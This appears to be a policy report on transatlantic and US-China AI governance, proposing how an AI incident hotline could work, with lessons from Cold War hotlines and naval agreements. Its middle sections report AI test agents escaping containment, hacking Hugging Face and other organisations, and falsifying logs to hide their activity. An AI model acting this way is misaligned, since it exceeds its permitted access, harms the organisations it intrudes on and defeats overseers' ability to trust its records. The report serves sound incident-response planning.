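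China is not a member and does not appear to have said publicly whether it wants to join. Its preference for UN bodies gives it a reason to be wary of a group of ten that it did not help found. The network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institution. Chinese researchers can still use much of its work, because the guidance, the prompts from the second exercise and CAISI's hacking tests are public. But they cannot question the testers about a result or help choose the next subject.

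### Disagreement over the AI Act

One purpose of the transatlantic roadmap was to keep US and EU regulation from diverging, but by late 2026 the two still differed widely. The EU's AI Act included fines. In September, American developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

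The two governments therefore still disagreed after years of dialogue, though they might have been further apart without it. Companies have done more to narrow these differences. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, presumably because they want to sell in Europe.

In July 2024, American, British and EU competition authorities agreed on three principles for AI markets: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Even so, the European Commission opened cases against two American companies, Meta and Google, over their AI services in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*.

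In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. European Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

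In October the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, so it was unclear whether the Act applied. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

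Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. As of 5 December the Commission had not announced any, and a spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information. Proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual sales. They could also increase tension with Washington, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

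According to public accounts, the Commission learned about the incidents from the companies, not from the American government. It could expect answers because the companies do business in Europe and European law gives it the power to ask. This is a good way to get information about a foreign laboratory, and it does not depend on friendly relations between governments. But it works only where the laboratory has customers to lose, so China could not use it with the leading American developers, which do not offer their models there. The risk of a fine may also make companies less candid in other channels, such as their engineers' conversations with the AI Office's scientists.

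### Talks about China and talks with China

American and European officials met in Brussels in early December 2026 for the eighth round of their dialogue on China, the first since September 2024. The Egyptian outlet El Balad, citing the State Department, reports that they exchanged strategic assessments of China and discussed economic security and foreign policy. China did not take part, so the talks are not a channel between rivals. The meeting also does not show that the Trade and Technology Council has revived.

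They do show that allies can resume talks on one subject while disputing others. UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says Washington had proposed new tariffs on EU goods the week before. EU ministers were also discussing an American bill that could force the Dutch company ASML to stop servicing chipmaking equipment in China.

In November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, agreed to set up a bilateral dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, Taiwan's UDN reports. It is only an agreement so far, but Australia is well placed to make the dialogue technical, because its institute ran models in two of the network's three exercises. Australia could explain to Chinese specialists how the network tests agents, using only published material. If it shared more than that, Washington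 might worry, since Australia is a US ally.

The EU and China have discussed AI in a broader dialogue on digital policy, but there is little public evidence that they have a working channel on testing advanced models. The political climate is also unfavorable. In October the French and German leaders proposed a way to quickly exclude Chinese companies from the EU market.

### Which practices rivals could use

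Before comparing secret models, rivals could rehearse on a public one by repeating the 2024 mathematics test almost unchanged. Its participants also discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing in advance how to report negative results. These precautions would be more valuable between rivals, because a state that has committed to a method cannot change it after seeing an unwelcome score. Human graders from both countries could also mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks, which would show whether the graders mean the same thing by "safe".

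Other practices depend on the participants being allies. France contributed one of its internal hacking benchmarks to the second exercise, and a government would be reckless to give a rival such a benchmark. Having one institute run the tests while the others grade the answers saves money, but the graders have to trust that institute. The institutes also have to trust each other not to use mistakes for propaganda. The network could admit to a misnamed file and a six-point error because its members had little reason to embarrass each other.

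Exercises among allies can also continue when one member does not take part. The United States stayed out of the third exercise, but nine other members went ahead and still used American code. A joint test between Washington and Beijing could not continue if either government pulled out.

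## Designing a channel for AI incidents

An incident channel is a standing line through which one government tells another about a serious AI event. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but the agreement is one sentence long. The White House did not define "incident", and InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out within days that it also gave no starting date and did not specify what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public account of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the hotline was still a concept, according to Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

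Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants either government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The American proposal in September covered only incidents that affect national security. American press accounts relayed by Wang give examples, including AI that runs out of control and attacks on critical facilities. Most of the design is still undecided, so the rules and time limits proposed below have no official standing.

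### What companies report to their own government

A government cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

The alternative is to leave reporting to the companies. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Reuters reported before the September talks that Washington had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Voluntary reporting is quick to arrange, and engineers may be franker when no penalty follows. But the company then decides what to tell its government, and it has most reason to keep quiet about its worst failures. Compulsory reporting removes that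 choice, though company lawyers will want to review each report before it is sent. One compromise is a short compulsory first report that regulators may not use as evidence against the company. Regulators would lose some evidence but would probably learn of incidents sooner.

The longest delay may come before a company reports an incident. According to Wang, OpenAI's test agents were at work from 8 to 13 July, and about 700 of them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company's first account of an incident could therefore rely on records that the agent altered. The company's reporting deadline should start when its staff have good reason to suspect an intrusion, because waiting for proof could take days. The report should identify any logs the agent could have changed.

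Open-weight models need a different rule. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights may never learn that a customer's copy has broken into a computer system. Bessent's phrase "its models" does not make clear who should call Beijing if an operator in Texas runs a Chinese model that enters a computer in Shanghai. The government of the country where the operator works should place the call, because it is best placed to have the agent switched off. But small operators may not know that they have to report incidents.

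### The threshold

Two of the experts VOA interviewed expect different thresholds for notification. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June, the OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for health statistics, though the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. A similar intrusion in China would require notification under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

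Staff can quickly confirm unauthorised access, but it is common. Serious harm is rarer, but by the time it is evident, the victim usually knows about it too. Wang cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July, most of which did no real damage. Suppose 300 such incidents crossed the Pacific in a month, and the other government could mistake three of them for attacks.

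| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents notified | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Minor incidents notified | 60 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Share of alerts that are serious | 5 percent | 67 percent |
| Serious incidents left in silence | 0 | 1 |

These invented figures illustrate the difficulty of setting a threshold. With the low threshold, duty officers read 20 minor alerts for every serious one and will start to skim them. Each alert also reveals something about the sender's models and its companies' security. The high threshold leaves one dangerous incident a month unexplained. Silence could be worse with a channel than without one, because a government that expects to be told about accidents may assume an unreported intrusion is deliberate.

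Two levels of notice would reduce both problems. A government would call at once if an agent entered a system that runs a hospital, a power grid, payments or armed forces, or if an agent was still active in any system across the border. It would report other intrusions in a weekly list. The list would regularly show a rival which models misbehave, so the two sides might prefer to exchange only the number of intrusions of each type.

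### Who decides what is serious

The September texts do not specify whether each government judges for itself how serious an incident is or both judge together. Wang thinks Beijing mainly fears that Washington will write the definition alone and then use it to make demands whenever it likes. Chinese officials ask for reciprocity in general terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, described the AI dialogue as grounded in respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

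Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV made more specific demands in a post that the Center for American Progress treats as a signal of Beijing's conditions. CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and wanted the United States to prove first that any rules bound American companies equally. The think tank replies that the second condition is mostly met, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028. That seems generous, because the audits have not begun and the federal framework for reviewing new models is secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how it treats anyone.

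If the sender alone decides which incidents to report, it can protect its secrets but also dismiss an embarrassing incident as minor. If the receiver decides, it can demand information about any laboratory in the other country that interests it. A joint panel would be fairer but too slow for an emergency, and neither government is likely to open its companies' logs to a third party. The two sides could avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance on a list of observable events to report, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's network. The sender would decide whether to report anything else, and the receiver could ask about an event it had noticed and expect an answer. The list should not mention intent because, as the former American diplomat Kimmel observes in the newsletter ChinaTalk, neither side trusts the other to judge it.

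Reciprocity should mean that both countries have the same duties, even if one sends more notices. American companies run many of the most capable agents and have disclosed several failures, so Washington might well send more at first. If it waited for a Chinese notice in return for each one, the exchange would soon stop. But if a year passed with American notices and no Chinese ones, Washington would have fair reason to ask why.

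### Staff and proof of identity

Triolo expects the line to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. A safety institute has people who understand the logs, but it may have nobody on duty at night and no authority to speak for the government. The trade teams that run the dialogue have that authority but lack the technical expertise. A military command centre is staffed around the clock, but a call from one may make a company's accident look like an act of war.

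A sensible arrangement would staff the desk around the clock with an engineer and an official authorized to send a first message without asking a minister. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people per seat on 40-hour weeks, and five or six allowing for leave. The two seats would need about a dozen people in each capital, which would cost little. The desk also needs a quick way to reach the country's leader. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should soon reach both leaders.

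The officer who receives a message must know that it is real, because a forged alert could start a crisis. A telephone call lets officials ask questions, but software can now imitate a voice. A written message is easier to translate and can carry a digital signature.

1. Each government creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which its officials hand to the other side in person.
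2. The sender signs the message with the private key.
3. The receiver checks the signature with the public key.
4. The receiver then calls back on a number the two sides have already agreed.

The channel's equipment should not share a network with anything a runaway agent might reach. A true warning could fail strict checks if the person who holds the key is unreachable, so the receiver should call back about an unsigned urgent warning instead of discarding it. Even a message with a valid signature may be false, because the signature only identifies the sender.

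### Timing, secrets and the duty to reply

A first message can be quick and incomplete or slow and reliable. A quick one will sometimes contain mistakes, and the correction may look like a change of story. If the sender marks each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown, a later correction should cause less suspicion. These limits would keep both levels of notice moving:

| Step | Deadline runs from | Urgent incident | Other incident worth a message |
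|---|---|---|---|
| Company tells its government | Good reason to suspect an intrusion | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Government sends first message | Company's report | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Other government acknowledges it | Arrival of the message | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Other government replies in substance | Acknowledgement | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Sender gives an update | First message | 4 hours | 48 hours |

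The channel would allow at most 2 hours and 10 minutes between suspicion and acknowledgement for an urgent incident, and 25 hours for any other incident. Shorter limits would leave no time to check whether the intrusion was real, while longer ones would give the victim more time to find the intruder and blame the wrong people.

Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The receiver needs to know which of its systems the agent entered, when, and from which network addresses, so that it can block the traffic. It does not need the model's weights or the design of the test. If the flaw the agent used is still open, the receiver needs to know about that too, but disclosing it could expose the sender, whose own systems may have the same flaw. The sender could name the faulty software and leave out a working method of attack. Any such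 message would still reveal to a rival that the model can break in.

If the receiver had no duty to reply, the sender would not know whether anyone had read the warning. A duty to answer in full would force the receiver to reveal what it can and cannot detect on its own networks. The receiver should therefore first send an acknowledgement that names the official who read the message and confirms nothing else. In a later reply, it could say whether the activity has stopped and whether it is treating the event as an accident for now, without describing its evidence.

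### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, two days before the New York talks, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. According to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air.

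Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the report more closely and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, officials halted the operation before anything happened at sea. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before.

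The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, where the original intelligence came from, commented. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said which checks the report went through or whether the analyst noticed the mistake. Wang writes that a senior analyst stopped the operation and that the cargo was supposedly bound for Iran, but retellings closer to CNN's text do not support either detail. There is no public sign that Beijing knew at the time. When asked later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter.

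Wang uses the dates of the story and the summit to present the near miss as the origin of the channel. Neither government has connected the two, and Xiao Qian had already proposed such a channel in May, so the story can at most have added urgency.

The channel would have been little use before the mistake was discovered, because American officials thought they had found a weapons shipment and so had no AI incident to report. The case was also neither an accident during AI research nor a deliberate attack using AI, the two kinds of incident that Sisson described to VOA. A second look inside the American government caught the mistake. A label on the report showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted that look sooner. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says that the government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

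American officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but the question would have warned a guilty ship, and a denial would have told them very little. Suppose they thought there was a 50 percent chance that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. If China would deny it 95 percent of the time when it was true and always when it was false, a denial lowers the estimate only to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

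An offer to let inspectors open the containers at the next port is better evidence. If China would make that offer 10 percent of the time when the accusation is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the estimate falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14 percent. These probabilities are also made up, but they illustrate why it is useful to ask for something the other side can show.

The AI line would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. An early admission that the intelligence was wrong, with an order to withdraw, might have kept Chinese commanders from treating the boarding as the start of a campaign. That message should go over a military line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI and military desks should be able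 to transfer calls to each other, since an officer looking at a boarding party will not know that a chatbot caused the boarding.

The presidents' reported agreement in November to keep humans involved in major military operations would not have prevented the mistake either, because people were involved at every stage. One sent the false report, others acted on it, and others caught it.

### A first notification for a runaway agent

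Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets out of its test environment and enters a Chinese public agency's computers. The company cuts it off and tells Washington. A first message could read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Notice 1, 14 March, 09:40 UTC. First report. Parts of it may prove wrong. |
| Event | An AI agent under test at a company in the United States entered a computer system that appears to belong to a public agency in China. |
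| Confirmed | The agent connected to the addresses in the attached list between 02:10 and 05:35 UTC. The company cut its access at 05:50. |
| Suspected | The agent read files on one server. |
| Unknown | Whether it copied or changed files. Whether another copy of it is running. The agent could edit some of the company's logs. |
| Government role | We know of no government instruction to enter this system. We are still checking. |
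| Request | Please block the listed addresses, keep your records for these hours, and tell us at once if the activity continues. |
| Next step | We will send an update by 09:40 UTC on 15 March. The duty officer's name and number are attached. |

The draft message lists what is unknown. A company might have written only that it had found no evidence of stolen files, which a reader in Beijing could take to mean that no theft had occurred, when it might mean only that the logs were gone. The draft omits the names of the company and the model, which protects the company but makes it harder for Chinese engineers to recognise the agent's behaviour. Washington could add the names in the update.

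Chinese officials most want to know whether the sentence about the government's role is true, but it is also the hardest for them to check. The list of addresses is better evidence. Chinese engineers can use it to find whatever the agent did, so a spy agency that sent the list would ruin its own operation. This evidence is much stronger if the message arrives before China has found the intruder, because a spy agency that has already been caught loses little by calling the intrusion an accident.

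### How the line could fail

A call may go unanswered because the duty officer is asleep or because leaders have ordered silence, as when China's military did not take the US defence secretary's call over a crisis line in 2023. A written message copied to the embassy at least reaches someone. The sender should transmit it even during a political freeze, because officials may later want proof of the attempt.

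The receiver may also disbelieve the message. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack. A receiver that doubts the explanation can still block the addresses and hold off retaliating until the promised update arrives. Such restraint would be much less justified after a second or third claimed accident in the same ministry's network.

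A sender could hide its fault by admitting to three hours of intrusion when it knew of six days, or by blaming an unknown customer. The receiver can compare the account with its own records, and both sides should exchange a final report within 30 days. But the sending government may have repeated a company's lie or an agent's falsified log in good faith, so it should be able to correct its account without penalty if it does so before anyone exposes the error.

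The last danger is that the receiver uses a notice against the sender, by publishing it or citing it to justify sanctions. The sender would then probably stop sending notices. Kimmel writes that earlier talks between the two countries turned into airings of grievances, and the same would happen to an incident desk that took complaints about chip controls or copied models. Each side could promise to keep notices confidential for a week unless people were in danger, but victims might then wait a week to learn that an agent had been in their files. If the press found out first, a leader under pressure would probably ignore the promise.

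### Drills

The simplest drill is an unannounced test message at a random hour, including nights and holidays, which the other side must acknowledge within ten minutes. Monthly tests are too few, because a desk that fails 22 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 12 in a year ((1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05). With weekly tests, a desk would need a failure rate under 6 percent to have the same chance of passing all 52. The tests should continue when other talks stop, because answering when relations are good does not show that a desk will answer in a crisis.

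A second drill would test whether both sides apply the reporting threshold in the same way. Each side receives the same 20 invented incidents and decides separately which it would report. If each side picked half of them at random, their answers would match on about ten. Fifteen or more matches would happen by chance only about one time in 50, but 15 would still leave five incidents that only one side would report. A pass mark of 18 seems reasonable, and the two sides should discuss every mismatch afterwards.

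The early exercises could use real incidents that are already public. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. The two desks could then replay the attack hour by hour against the time limits. In Kimmel's poll of seven former American officials, only two of 12 topics for an AI dialogue scored above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. Another exercise could therefore cover a flaw in software that both countries use, which would give each side a reason to want the warning.

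Companies need to take part in the tests as well, because even a perfect line between capitals won't help much if a laboratory waits four days to call its own government. Once or twice a year, officials could present a company with a simulated intrusion, without notice, and measure how long it takes for word to get from its engineers to the other government and be acknowledged. A harder version would begin with a false intelligence report about a ship and test whether anyone asked where it came from. If either side missed three tests in a row without explanation, the other should tell its military commanders not to rely on the line.

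## What hotlines, military talks and the 2015 cyber agreement achieved

Rival states have run crisis lines and military safety talks since 1963, so the designers of an AI incident channel have some history to learn from. That history is hard to interpret because, where behaviour improved, relations had often improved too, or one government had just threatened the other with sanctions, and either could explain the change.

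### The Washington-Moscow hotline in 1967

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Before it had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. The line has always carried written messages rather than calls, because officials feared that leaders would misunderstand speech. Operators typed each message on a teleprinter in the sender's language, and translators worked at the receiving end. Washington and Moscow took turns sending a test message every hour.

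Leaders first used the line in earnest during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, and he and President Johnson had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was with Johnson's advisers that week and later described the exchanges to an official, whose notes are the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

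Thompson thought the line was most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft to the scene, and Soviet commanders might have thought it was joining the war, so Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing. According to testimony the next day, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, American officials at first suspected Egypt and used the line to send Cairo a warning through Moscow, then used it again to cancel the warning. Thompson does not mention this mistake, but if it happened, the correction came in time.

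Johnson's first reply reached Moscow at 8:59 a.m. on 5 June, 12 minutes after he approved it, according to the notes on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. But when Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces on 6 June, Kosygin took more than eight hours to respond. In the meantime the Soviet delegate at the UN accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which Kosygin then wanted to get out of. A faster link would not have helped, because the confusion was inside the Soviet government. The operators also caused confusion. The Americans asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so Johnson's first message began that way, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

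On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson sent a calm reply. Tension eased soon afterwards, mainly because Israel accepted a ceasefire. Johnson's advisers learned of this from the televised Security Council debate. The hotline therefore did little to end the crisis. It more plausibly prevented a misunderstanding over the *Liberty*, but the evidence is one participant's opinion, and nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the message.

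In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained nuclear incident that could raise the risk of war. Leaders have also continued to use the hotline for warnings. In October 2016 President Obama used it to tell Vladimir Putin not to use hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

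### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other and pilots flew mock attacks on the other side's ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes by an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. Washington had proposed talks two months earlier. Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

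*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists the rules. Ships must stay clear of each other's formations, and spying ships must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the navies pass complaints through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review them. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on non-military ships. Sailors on the other ship can photograph nearly all breaches of these rules.

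Supporters often point to a fall in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes the figure from an article by a retired American admiral and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler, gives a total of over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with China's navy. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 in less than eight years, yet the book runs to 2016. Either incidents almost stopped after the early 1970s or, more likely, the two counts use different definitions. The fall from 100 to 40 may be real, but the figures are not a reliable measurement of it.

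The improvement could also have come from détente, the general easing of relations at the time. Nixon and Brezhnev signed several agreements at the same summit, and both had reasons to restrain their captains. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. But the improvement outlasted détente. In 1985, after several years of very poor relations, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were still well below the level of the 1960s.

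The annual reviews provide the best evidence. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans complained about it. The United States also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes both examples. Each change followed a specific complaint, so it is hard to attribute them to the general mood. Still, Lehman gave no dates or numbers, and he was praising an arrangement that his own navy ran.

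The reviews had also continued in 1980, despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier. That April the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. American admirals considered postponing the review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went on schedule but declined the lavish outings, and its Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

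The agreement has gaps. Its rules apply to the high seas, but in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The rules also require ships to keep well clear but set no minimum distance, so captains can disagree about how close is too close. The reviews have lapsed more than once. Stars and Stripes' *Russian, American naval officials discuss safety at sea* reports that the 2015 meeting was the first since November 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea.

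### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch for nuclear incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine. The centres that opened in 1988 had the smaller job of transmitting the notifications that arms control agreements required. According to CIA reports cited in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), Soviet negotiators insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, although some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the plan.

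The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. Officers in Washington work around the clock, translating each message and passing it to the agencies that need it. Every two hours, staff at one centre check that someone is on duty at the other. In their first nine months the centres exchanged 1,800 messages, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The traffic grew under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Treaty Data Shows Treaty Keeping Lid On Strategic Nukes* gives 2,387 notifications in one 12-month period, or six or seven a day.

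Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that heavy traffic does not prove that the risk of war fell, and instead compare two episodes. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on alert while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar operators, and President Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have got through if Norway had been able to send it to the Russian centre.

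That is plausible, since the Russian centre belongs to the defence ministry. But the notice got lost inside the Russian government, which could also happen to a message sent to a different office. The American message in 2001 was sensible, but relations were good then, and Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush. Gottemoeller also led the American team that negotiated New START, so she is not a neutral judge of the centres that served it. She and Zhukov concede there is little public evidence that the centres prevented an accidental escalation.

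There is stronger evidence that the centres last. Their duty officers stayed in contact after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while a channel between senior American and Russian commanders, suspended since autumn 2021, reopened only in February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). But the centres had less to transmit, as Russia last exchanged data under New START in March 2022, according to Teasdale's *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*.

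New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an arms control treaty for the first time since 1972. But *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that simple agreements on missile launches have proved durable. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of when and where it will launch a long-range missile and where the missile will come down. This promise is easy to keep, and the other side can check it with satellites and radar.

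### American and Chinese forces before 2023

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998 that set up regular meetings on safety but no rules of conduct. It did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane on 1 April 2001, about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island, and China held the crew for 11 days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The agreement did not help to get the crew home, and the two sides held a special meeting under it only that September.

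Pedrozo, who worked in the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, argues that copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement would not help. Two of his reasons are strong. First, Washington and Moscow both wanted their warships to move freely through the world's oceans, whereas China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone (within 200 nautical miles of its coast). Second, much of the Chinese harassment came from fishery patrols and civilian boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to brake hard. Pedrozo also feared that an agreement would flatter China's navy by treating it as an equal, but this worry is outdated because China's navy now has more ships than any other.

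In December 2013 the American cruiser *Cowpens* had to swerve to avoid a warship escorting China's first aircraft carrier. The following October the two governments agreed to speed up talks on a code of conduct (Blanchard, *China says agrees with U.S. to speed up military conduct talks*). They adopted rules for encounters at sea that November and added rules for aircraft in 2015. Dangerous encounters continued, and Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* lists several from after 2014. The rules may still have had an effect, because the Chinese navy was growing and the two forces were meeting more often.

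### The refused calls and the Pentagon's count

Beijing suspended the maritime meetings and the defence hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That June, China also declined a formal meeting between Austin and its defence minister, Li Shangfu, and complained that Li was still under American sanctions. Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked in Beijing later that month for military talks to resume, but did not secure them, according to *US and China must establish military communications* (2023), an opinion article in The Boston Globe.

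The Pentagon's best-known count, published in October 2023, reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the entire previous decade, and nearly 300 including those of allied aircraft. The Pentagon itself decided which intercepts were risky. China rejects the label and says the Americans cause the danger by spying near its coast. The count also does not include the number of American flights, so readers cannot work out whether each flight had become more dangerous.

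American officials later said that risky intercepts had become less common after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023 and agreed to restore military contacts. No comparable figure seems to have been published for the next two years, so the size of the decline is unknown. It is also unclear whether talks caused it. The maritime meetings resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, and Xi could have ordered pilots to be more careful once he wanted calmer relations. Evidence that pilots changed a specific habit after a specific complaint, as in Lehman's examples, would support the case for talks much better.

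### The talks in November 2026

The American and Chinese armed forces have held maritime talks twice a year since April 2024, through a change of American president and a trade war. In November 2025, according to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*, they reviewed actual encounters between their ships and aircraft, as the Soviet and American navies used to. They met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026) reports that they reviewed the past year under the 2014 encounter rules and agreed on topics for 2027. Neither side seems to have published how many violations it raised.

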